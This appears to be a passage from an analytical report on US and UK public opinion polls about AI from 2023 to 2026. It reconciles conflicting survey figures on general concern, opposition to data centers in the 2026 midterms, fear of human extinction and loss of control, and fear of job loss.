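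General pessimism about the country does not explain the jump. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, regularly asks Americans whether the country is heading in the wrong direction. The share who said yes rose from 71% in December 2022 to 74% in August 2023, a much smaller change than in Pew's AI question.

People have also heard more about AI. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew report from September 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues found that 47% of adults had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. Only 5% had heard nothing. Eileen Yam, a co-author, told Wiblin that only 21% thought others were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought they were making it a smaller deal.

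In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov finding that 62% of registered voters were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI. Another survey from that year estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in everyday life. These results can both be right, because a person can express concern about AI when a pollster brings it up but seldom think about it otherwise. A lawmaker who said in 2023 that most people worried little about AI day to day would have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer that they were comfortable with it.

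How strongly people feel about AI may also have changed since 2023, even though Pew's results have stayed flat. Pew asks which of two feelings is greater, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is now alarmed would give the same answer both times. There are signs of such a change. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that opinions of AI became much less favorable between December 2025 and September 2026, though they were still mixed. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year.

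A higher number from a different poll is weaker evidence that worry is rising. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported in September that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited. That is 18 points above Pew's June figure, but the two polls worded the question differently. If Pew dropped the "equally both" answer and half the people who now choose it said they were concerned, its figure would also be about 70%.

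### Autumn 2026

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

According to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of Americans said in February, before the AP-NORC poll, that AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The overall results of the two polls are similar, but they aren't directly comparable because 16% told Pew they weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly,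 compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. This gap probably reflects how the two organizations ask the question more than any softening of opinion, since an uncertain person who has to answer may well choose "about right". An advocate could fairly say that "about two-thirds" of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but shouldn't use these polls to argue that the share is rising or falling.

Most people who dislike the direction of AI seem to be wary rather than furious, so "revolt" is still a strong word for this mood. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Only 23% chose "scared", the same share that chose "hopeful". The list did not include "angry", so the survey may have missed some of the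 hostility.

Party differences look larger than they did in the spring. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18–21, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

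These polls used different questions, so they can't establish that the parties moved apart over the summer. But a question that YouGov has repeated since 2023 does suggest a growing divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed at about 45% among conservatives. As recently as September 2025, Yam told Wiblin that AI was not a polarized partisan issue. If the gap is real and lasts, politicians will be able to infer more about a district's views on AI from its past votes. Republicans in safe seats may also come to hear much less alarm from their constituents than Democrats do.

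### Three percent and more than half

In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. This was the result that people on X seized on just before the election. Yet exit polls found that a majority of voters considered AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Reason notes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. (NBC and CBS have long shared their exit polling, so this is probably one finding rather than two.)

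The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of questions. A voter who rates issues separately can call prices, health care, democracy and data centers all major factors. A voter who can name only one top issue has to choose, so the results don't show when an issue is a close second for millions of people. The 3% figure also covers only data centers, not AI as a whole, so someone afraid of losing a job to AI might well have answered "the economy".

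Other rankings put AI well below the leading issues. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey before the vote also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In September, Boudreau found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs but more than double AI's share in December 2025.

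Britschgi argues in Reason that the 3% figure shows how important data centers have become, since hardly anyone would have named them in 2024. This seems right about the trend. Britschgi also points out that voters' main complaint about data centers is that they could raise electricity prices, so some of the many voters who chose the cost of living may also be angry about data centers. That is plausible, but it does not mean that data centers decide how those people vote. Prices were high on the list of concerns long before most people had heard of data centers, and many of the same voters would presumably have named the cost of living anyway.

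### How a popular view can move few votes

An opinion on an issue changes a person's vote only if they see a difference between the candidates on that issue, care about it more than about their reasons to vote for the other candidate, and were not already planning to vote for the candidate who shares their opinion.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 720 oppose an AI data center in their community, in line with the 72% opposition that EconoTimes reported from one poll before the midterms. Suppose 30 of them consider it the top issue, in line with the 3% in the NBC poll. If 10 of those 30 think both candidates are equally tough on data centers, only 20 have a reason to choose between them. If 15 of the 20 would have voted for the tougher candidate anyway, only five change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by ten votes in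 1,000, or one percentage point.

All but the first two numbers in this example are invented, and the effect could be larger if the issue also swayed people who ranked it second or third. Even one percentage point can decide a close race. But the example shows why an advocate cannot conclude from 72% agreement that politicians who disagree will lose.

Republican voters in 2026 behaved much as this reasoning would predict. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News also says that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them, but the voting pattern doesn't show this. Large majorities of all voters were opposed and Democrats did well generally, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if data centers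 had not influenced anyone. To find an effect, pollsters would need to compare opponents with otherwise similar voters who don't mind data centers or, better, find people who changed their vote.

### What the midterm results add

Voters did oppose data centers when they could vote on them directly. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. That side took 73% of about 260,000 votes. (Britschgi, writing the day after the election, counted 41 measures and two defeats.) In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four decisions to rezone land for a data center. About 80% of voters chose to overturn all four, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

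Wording had some effect even here. Restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote in the 38 measures that used the words "data center", compared with 64% in the nine that didn't. The only defeat was among those nine, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring a public hearing and an outside review before large industrial projects could go ahead. Some voters may simply have disliked the extra bureaucracy.

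These results are better evidence of which way opinion leans than of how common that opinion is nationally or how much it matters to voters. The measures came disproportionately from places where a developer had proposed a project or residents had organized against one, and 21 of them were in Ohio. A ballot measure also isolates one issue, so people in Wilmington could vote against the rezoning without giving up their preferred candidate for governor. But it takes effort to collect signatures or campaign against a project that may no longer be going ahead, so at least some residents must have cared a lot.

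Elections for office are harder to interpret. Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data centers. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. According to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026), voters preferred them on almost every issue except immigration, so Democrats with no position on data centers might have won the same races.

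One analysis of advertising, mentioned in Reason, even found that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Britschgi's explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. This would fit the second condition in the example above, that voters must see a difference. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message, in which case their weaker results are poor evidence of whether it worked.

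Campaigners have drawn bolder conclusions. Three weeks after the election, the campaign group Climate Power announced that a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in politicians believing this, and an advantage on an issue doesn't measure how many votes the issue changed. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, though that question was about AI in general and was put to adults nationwide.

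Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election rather than an AI election, with data centers as the visible part of people's bills, and the polls mostly support this. The vote against data centers is therefore weaker evidence of fear of AI than it might seem. Someone who likes chatbots but objects to rising electricity bills could have voted for every one of those restrictions, as could someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity.

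### The argument from use

Some people doubt that the public is as worried about AI as it tells pollsters, because so many people use it. They argue, as economists often do about shoppers, that behavior is a better guide to what people think than survey answers are, because it requires time or money. AI use is indeed widespread. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, and 73% were willing to let it help with day-to-day tasks at least a little. By September 2026, a majority told Navigator Research that they used AI at least once a day.

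Estimates of how much people use AI depend on how the question is worded. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, only 18% said they used "AI tools" at least daily, and 26% said they never did. Pew asked about "interacting" with AI, which can include things people didn't choose, such as a recommendation or an automated reply. Pew also found that only 13% said they would let AI assist them a lot.

The main reply is that people can use something without approving of its effects on society, just as people who drive to work can want less traffic. In the same Pew survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. In YouGov's spring survey, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive. People were about evenly divided on its effects on their own lives, with 31% expecting positive effects and 28% expecting negative ones.

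The reply is less clear-cut than that last result suggests, because other polls find that people also expect harm to themselves. Wiblin cites Pew data in which 43% of Americans thought AI would harm them personally and 24% thought they would benefit. Many people use AI while expecting to be worse off overall, perhaps because their employer or school requires it, or because refusing would not protect them from other people's use of it. Yam says in the interview that people chose to use the internet, but they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives.

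Young adults interact with AI more than older people do, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that they were the most likely to expect it to be bad both for society and for them personally. This counts against the argument that using AI shows a lack of worry. In 2025, 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. These findings compare age groups, so the heaviest users within each group could still be the least worried. The trend over time also counts against the argument, because opinions of AI fell between December 2025 and September 2026 even though a majority were by then using it every day.

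The public also doesn't seem to worry this much about every new technology. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% told Pew they liked having access to so much information. Yam rightly warns that the comparison is loose. Whether people like having so much information is a much narrower question than whether a technology does more harm than good.

The argument from people's use of AI is more convincing when applied to how much the issue matters to them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is unlikely to choose a senator because they oppose AI, and may well resist a rule that takes the chatbot away. Advocates who hear that 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast should not assume that all of them would give something up to slow it down.

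### When each impression stopped being accurate

Since 2023, it has been wrong to think that Americans are mostly relaxed about AI. Before then, a politician could reasonably have thought that the typical American had mixed feelings. Anyone whose impression of public opinion dates from 2022 would now underestimate concern by about 14 points on Pew's question. But even at the end of 2025, fewer than one in twelve Americans named AI as a policy priority, so campaign strategists who ignored it weren't misreading their voters. Ignoring it became risky during 2026, mainly because of data centers.

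People who see a public revolt against AI are right about the direction of opinion but premature about how much it matters to voters. Only about half the public is more concerned than excited, and in November 2026 very few voters named even data centers as their top issue, let alone AI as a whole. By that autumn, "revolt" was a fair description of opposition to nearby data centers. A campaigner who told an Ohio town council to expect about three quarters of residents to vote against one would have been roughly right, but would have been badly wrong to promise a Senate candidate the same share of voters.

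## Fear of extinction and loss of control

Some people think the public dismisses human extinction from AI as science fiction, while others think most of the public already fears it. A related fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them. Loss of control could lead to extinction, but someone can expect loss of control without expecting extinction.

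### Who held each belief

Several people have publicly backed the view that most of the public is afraid of AI. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a new American think tank, released a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* quotes the institute's founder, Daniel Colson, as saying that "the data is clear" and that Americans were wary of the next stages of AI. The institute wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion", so it had an interest in finding concern, but it acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

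The poll found that 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The AI Daily Brief (2023), a newsletter, reported this as "76% of Americans Think AI Could Cause Human Extinction". The headline omits "eventually" and changes a possible threat into a possible cause of extinction. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* remarked that surveys matched "the anecdotal evidence from talking to Uber drivers" that Americans worry about AI safety.

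*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published in September 2026, reports on a Politico poll that asked how likely people thought it was that AI could destroy humanity. The poll did not ask whether they were terrified. In YouGov's spring survey, only 23% had described themselves as "scared".

Few people have said on the record that the public dismisses the risk of extinction from AI. The closest statement comes from an online discussion of a 2023 YouGov poll, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. One participant argued that when pollsters ask about a concept people know nothing about, the answers "don't reflect real belief" and won't affect anyone's vote. Saying that the public has no real opinion is a milder claim than saying that it rejects the idea. Public First, a polling and policy firm, reported that people no longer saw human-level AI as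 science fiction, which suggests that someone believed they did. The belief that the public dismisses extinction risk may be more common in private than in print, or worried advocates may attribute it to their opponents more often than anyone holds it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought the AI Policy Institute's poll showed elite and popular opinion diverging, according to DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). This implies elites were less worried than the public, or at least less eager to slow AI down.

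### Seven questions from 2023

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an online survey of 2,444 American adults, conducted in April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities and weighted to represent the population. Respondents chose which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, the most common answer. Climate change came second, and asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI, though only 8% picked a pandemic.

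Elsey and Moss also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. Other pollsters asked different questions that spring and summer and got much larger numbers.

| What Americans said about AI in 2023 | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities, April |
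| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities, April |
| It is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction (no time limit) | 44% | YouGov, April |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 46% | YouGov, April |
| It could threaten civilization | 61% | Reuters/Ipsos, May |
| It could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% | AI Policy Institute, July |

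The Reuters/Ipsos figure comes from a poll of 4,415 adults, reported in *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds* (De Gent, 2023). The AI Policy Institute polled voters and the others polled adults, but that difference is far too small to explain a range from 4% to 76%. People could have cited genuine results from the same four months to argue either that the public was unconcerned or that it was terrified.

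Support for action was much more common than the expectation of extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. So at least 29% supported a pause without thinking extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. Expecting AI to do more harm than good in general predicted worry about AI in daily life better than expecting extinction did. Elsey and Moss suggest that harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction.

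### The polls of September 2026

September 2026 was an unusual time to ask people about extinction. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies had been panicking about public opinion even before Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity this decade.

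Politico polled more than 2,000 adults that month. Landymore and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore adds that 17% were "almost certain" it could, while 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Among 2024 voters, 70% of those who chose Kamala Harris and 60% of those who chose Trump saw at least a moderate chance. Only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt, a belief that would give people an easy reason to dismiss extinction.

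Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found even more concern. In it, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of the respondents, 52% chose humans using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. This slightly overstates the result, because a forced choice cannot measure how much greater one worry is. The question also does not separate extinction from lesser harms, since a person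 could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone.

Even so, 33% is a large share for a danger that many people are said to regard as science fiction. Other polls also show widespread concern about loss of control. According to SmarterArticles, an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults found that 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control, and 53% thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. At least one in ten respondents therefore considered loss of control at least somewhat likely without thinking the same of humanity's destruction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, though oversight could decline without any AI system turning against people.

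Quinnipiac's other results describe a public that expects harm and wants rules:

| Quinnipiac question, September 2026 | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI on their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none, 29% not so much, 21% some, 3% a lot |
| Importance of establishing guardrails for AI | 74% very important, 17% somewhat important |
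| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What American AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

These answers are poor evidence of how many people fear extinction, because at least 13% of adults supported the safety standards without being concerned about human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing down over stopping, with the public optimistic about AI's scientific benefits and worried about jobs.

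### How 4% and 73% can both be right

Most of the gap between Rethink Priorities' 4% and Quinnipiac's 73% three and a half years later comes from differences in the questions, not from growing fear of extinction.

Suppose a person puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% from nuclear war, 3% from AI and 1% from everything else. This person would name nuclear war as the most likely cause and would say that AI is not likely to cause extinction. But a 3% chance of everybody dying is alarming, so the person may well be "very concerned" that AI could threaten human survival. If every American held these views, 0% would name AI in a poll about the most likely cause, and 100% could say they were very concerned about AI in another poll, without anyone changing their mind.

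The share of people who choose AI from a list of threats depends on what else is on the list. In August 2025 YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% included AI, which put it fifth, while 55% included nuclear war, which came first. AI was chosen by 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, but climate change was chosen by 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans. Democrats may have chosen AI less often because more of them used a choice on climate change, even if they worried about AI just as much as Republicans did.

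The 2023 figures give a rough idea of how much each change in wording adds. The share rises from 4% to 22% when people rate the risk from AI over 50 years instead of picking the single most likely cause. It rises to 44% when the time limit is removed, although YouGov also used "somewhat likely" where Rethink Priorities used "moderately likely", and "moderately" may sound stronger. It rises to 76% when people are asked whether AI "could eventually pose a threat". Quinnipiac's poll three years later used broadly similar wording and found 73%.

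Asking about concern instead of likelihood adds little. In the same YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these. Many respondents may have answered both questions based on the same general impression of AI. Anxiety was probably a small part of their concern, since most people told Rethink Priorities that same month that AI worried them little or not at all in daily life.

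People also do not answer such questions with strict logic. YouGov found in 2026 that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 45% had that concern about AI alone in its spring survey. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but one might expect a question about technology in general to remind people of nuclear weapons and produce a much higher figure, so naming AI seems to prompt some of the worry.

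Long explanations may also prompt fear of extinction. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a survey of 2,000 adults. Respondents first read about AI that could outmaneuver human organizations and design better versions of itself (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). 66% then called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop such AI. Between 61% and 66% said the same of other risks, including concentrated power and changes to human values. Such similar results suggest that many people were reacting to the whole description rather than weighing each risk separately.

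But among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction is just ignorance, but the evidence is imperfect. Respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can deceive people, so a high score partly reflects familiarity with AI's dangers.

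### What has really changed since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The results of the first survey, which YouGov ran with 20,810 adults, and the spring 2026 survey are nearly identical. In between, concern fell from its November 2023 level (YouGov, 2023) to a low of 36% a year later (MarketingProfs), then rose again during 2025. Responses to Pew's broader question about concern and excitement did not dip in 2024, so fear of extinction can evidently fall while general unease about AI stays the same.

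YouGov found that by September 2026 this concern had grown by 19 points among liberals since 2023, but not among conservatives. If liberals are about 30% of adults and no one else's views changed, the national figure would rise by about six points, to roughly half. That increase would be far smaller than the differences that question wording produced within a few months in 2023.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's result from the spring. Part of the gap comes from undecided people, since 18% were not sure in YouGov's survey and only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. The remaining 20 points could come from Quinnipiac's softer wording ("could potentially threaten" instead of "will cause the end"), from the September news, or from both. However, Quinnipiac found that the share expecting more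 harm than good from AI had hardly changed since March, which suggests that the news had not greatly changed people's general view of AI.

The largest shift may have come earlier. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in June 2018 about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. Twelve percent thought the outcome would be "extremely bad", possibly including extinction. No later survey repeats that wording exactly, but YouGov has tracked a similar concern in Britain with a repeated question. Its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that, after six years of tracking, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival suddenly rose ten points in 2023.

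### Voters, experts and Clark's remark

Testing Clark's claim that elite and popular opinion were diverging requires asking both groups the same questions. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues did this in October 2023, two months after Clark's remark, for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts from around the world who had published at one of the three leading machine learning conferences in the previous three years.

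Each person judged 18 possible harms from advanced AI, including financial meltdown, terrorist attacks and extinction, using one slider for likelihood, from 0% to 100%, and another for impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The extinction item asked how likely it was that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction". Asking about likelihood and impact separately removes much of the ambiguity in asking about "concern".

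Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. They also considered the three existential risks (extinction, the collapse of civilization and a dystopia run by AI) more likely than experts did. Both groups thought these three were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. These views would lead somebody to rank AI low as a cause of extinction and still be very concerned about it. Voters also wanted slower development, while experts were more inclined to maintain or increase the pace.

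The result supports Clark's claim about AI researchers but can't support a claim about politicians, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not survey them. They e-mailed 8,000 experts and only 120 agreed to take part, so the expert sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned AI risks, whereas voters saw an advertisement for a survey about "societal issues". If the topic attracted the more worried experts, the real gap between researchers and voters was larger than the measured one.

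A policymaker who assumed that voters thought like AI researchers would therefore have underestimated public concern in 2023.

### What citizens thought other people believed

Few surveys on AI measure what people think others believe, but a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey did so for extinction risk. It asked ordinary citizens, but not advocates or lawmakers, what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Rethink Priorities estimated the actual share at 9%.

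Most citizens came close when guessing what share of others expected extinction soon. An estimated 64% put the share between 0% and 20%, and the most common answer was 0–10%. Because people had chosen ranges, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the average guess, which was 18%, or nine points too high. The median was 13%. Citizens thus slightly overestimated the share, and there was no sign of pluralistic ignorance.

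Elsey and Moss had asked the question partly to check honesty, since some people might hide a belief that could make them seem unhinged but freely attribute it to others. If so, the true share could be somewhat above 9%. A simpler explanation for the high guesses about others is that when the right answer is near zero, there is far more room to guess too high than too low. Either way, an advocate who believed in 2023 that most Americans expected extinction within a decade was off by more than 40 points and judged public opinion much less accurately than the public did.

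### Each belief in 2023 and in late 2026

In November 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and 47% were not. A lawmaker who assumed that hardly anyone took the idea seriously was therefore wrong, as was an advocate who assumed that most people feared it, though the advocate was only a few points too high. Few of the 76% who saw a possible eventual threat can have thought extinction was imminent.

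By late 2026, the belief that the public dismisses the risk of extinction was wrong. Only about a quarter of people in a Quinnipiac poll said they were unconcerned, and 22% in a Politico poll said the risk was very small or nonexistent. Even in the calmer spring, YouGov found more people concerned (45%) than unconcerned (38%).

The belief that most people fear extinction is now accurate if "fear" means being at least somewhat concerned that it could happen, but only a minority are very concerned (38% in Quinnipiac's poll and 18% in YouGov's spring survey). Polls differ on whether most people expect extinction. In the Yahoo News/YouGov survey, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely, but Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called it likely in a poll that ended in June 2026.

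Expecting extinction also had little effect on voters' priorities in Jain's poll. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. This leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to rounding. "Don't care" is a harsh description of the other voters who expected extinction, because they may think it is far off or doubt that any politician can prevent it.

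In the 2023 forum discussion, someone replying to the skeptic predicted that people would become very concerned about such risks once AI was more prominent. Three years later, this looks right about liberals but so far wrong about conservatives. The September polls may also have measured concern at a peak, because people answered them during weeks of alarming news. Advocates who want to quote the 73% in 2027 should first check for a newer poll that asks the same question.

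## Fear of job loss

One view is that people "really" fear for their jobs, while other AI risks mostly worry elites. Nobody appears to have asked lawmakers or campaigners which AI risk they think the public fears most, so it is unclear how many of them hold this view. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, an article about a June 2026 Pew survey, stated it clearly: "The biggest fear for most people? Job replacement". Pew's published results could not have shown this, because they did not compare job loss with any other fear.

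The belief that job loss is the public's main fear about AI combines two claims, that many people fear job loss and that they fear it more than anything else AI might do. People who hold this belief also tend to conflate three measures. In recent American polls, about seven in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, about four in ten workers fear for their own jobs, and fewer than one in ten of those who see high risks from AI name job loss when asked what worries them about it.

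### Jobs in the country

Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed, 71% said fewer, 5% said more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. Park reports that 64% expected fewer jobs in 2024, and that the share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

This question does not measure how many jobs people expect to disappear, or how much they mind. Someone who expects a 2% cut over two decades gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked British respondents about a more severe outcome, whether AI would eliminate "far more jobs than it creates", leading to widespread unemployment. In April 2026 its pollster surveyed 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university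 students and 506 employers (senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten staff).

| View of AI and jobs (%) | Public | Young people | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses | 69 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57 | 56 | 55 | 37 |
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17 | 22 | 33 | 49 |
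| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22 | 28 | 34 | 10 |
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28 | 46 | 56 | 69 |

Employers were nearly as worried as the public about the economic impact of job losses, but much less likely to expect widespread unemployment. A minister who assumed the public shared employers' views would underestimate public worry by 6 points and the expectation of widespread unemployment by 20 points. Students were about as likely as the public to expect widespread unemployment and twice as likely to expect enough new jobs. Both are possible because only 12% of students said they didn't know, compared with 26% of the public.

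Fear of job loss is also hard to separate from elite concern. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office work within five years, a prediction he has since modified. King's College London found that 56% of the British public thought the original prediction at least fairly likely. Only 25% thought the same of a more hopeful World Economic Forum forecast that AI would displace about 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly twice as many. The survey can't show whether people got their pessimism from warnings like Amodei's or reached it themselves.

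People's fear of job loss does not seem to come from overestimating how much work AI could affect. When people were asked what share of British workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, their median guess was 35%, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is about 70%.

### One's own job

Far fewer people fear for their own job. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. The figure was 50% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 32% among Republicans, so a Republican legislator who talks mainly to supporters may hear less of this worry than a Democratic one.

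The 41% applies only to people with jobs. Annenberg's full results show that 30% of adults were not working and that 28% of all adults were worried. Ten percent of all adults, equal to about one worker in seven, were very worried. A campaigner who told a committee that "four in ten Americans fear losing their jobs to AI" would overstate the share by about 13 points and omit that the question also covered shorter hours.

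The British result is similar. Among workers in the King's survey, 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job and 55% were not. Yet 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, so at least 31% were worried about job losses in general but not about their own. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026), a presentation of the study's findings, describes the general attitude as "other jobs are at risk, not ours". Workers with a higher education were more likely to be worried about their own jobs than those without (45% compared with 34%).

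American workers also distinguish between job losses in their industry and the loss of their own job. According to the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 60% of workers in 2025 expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry, but only 10% were concerned about losing their own job to it.

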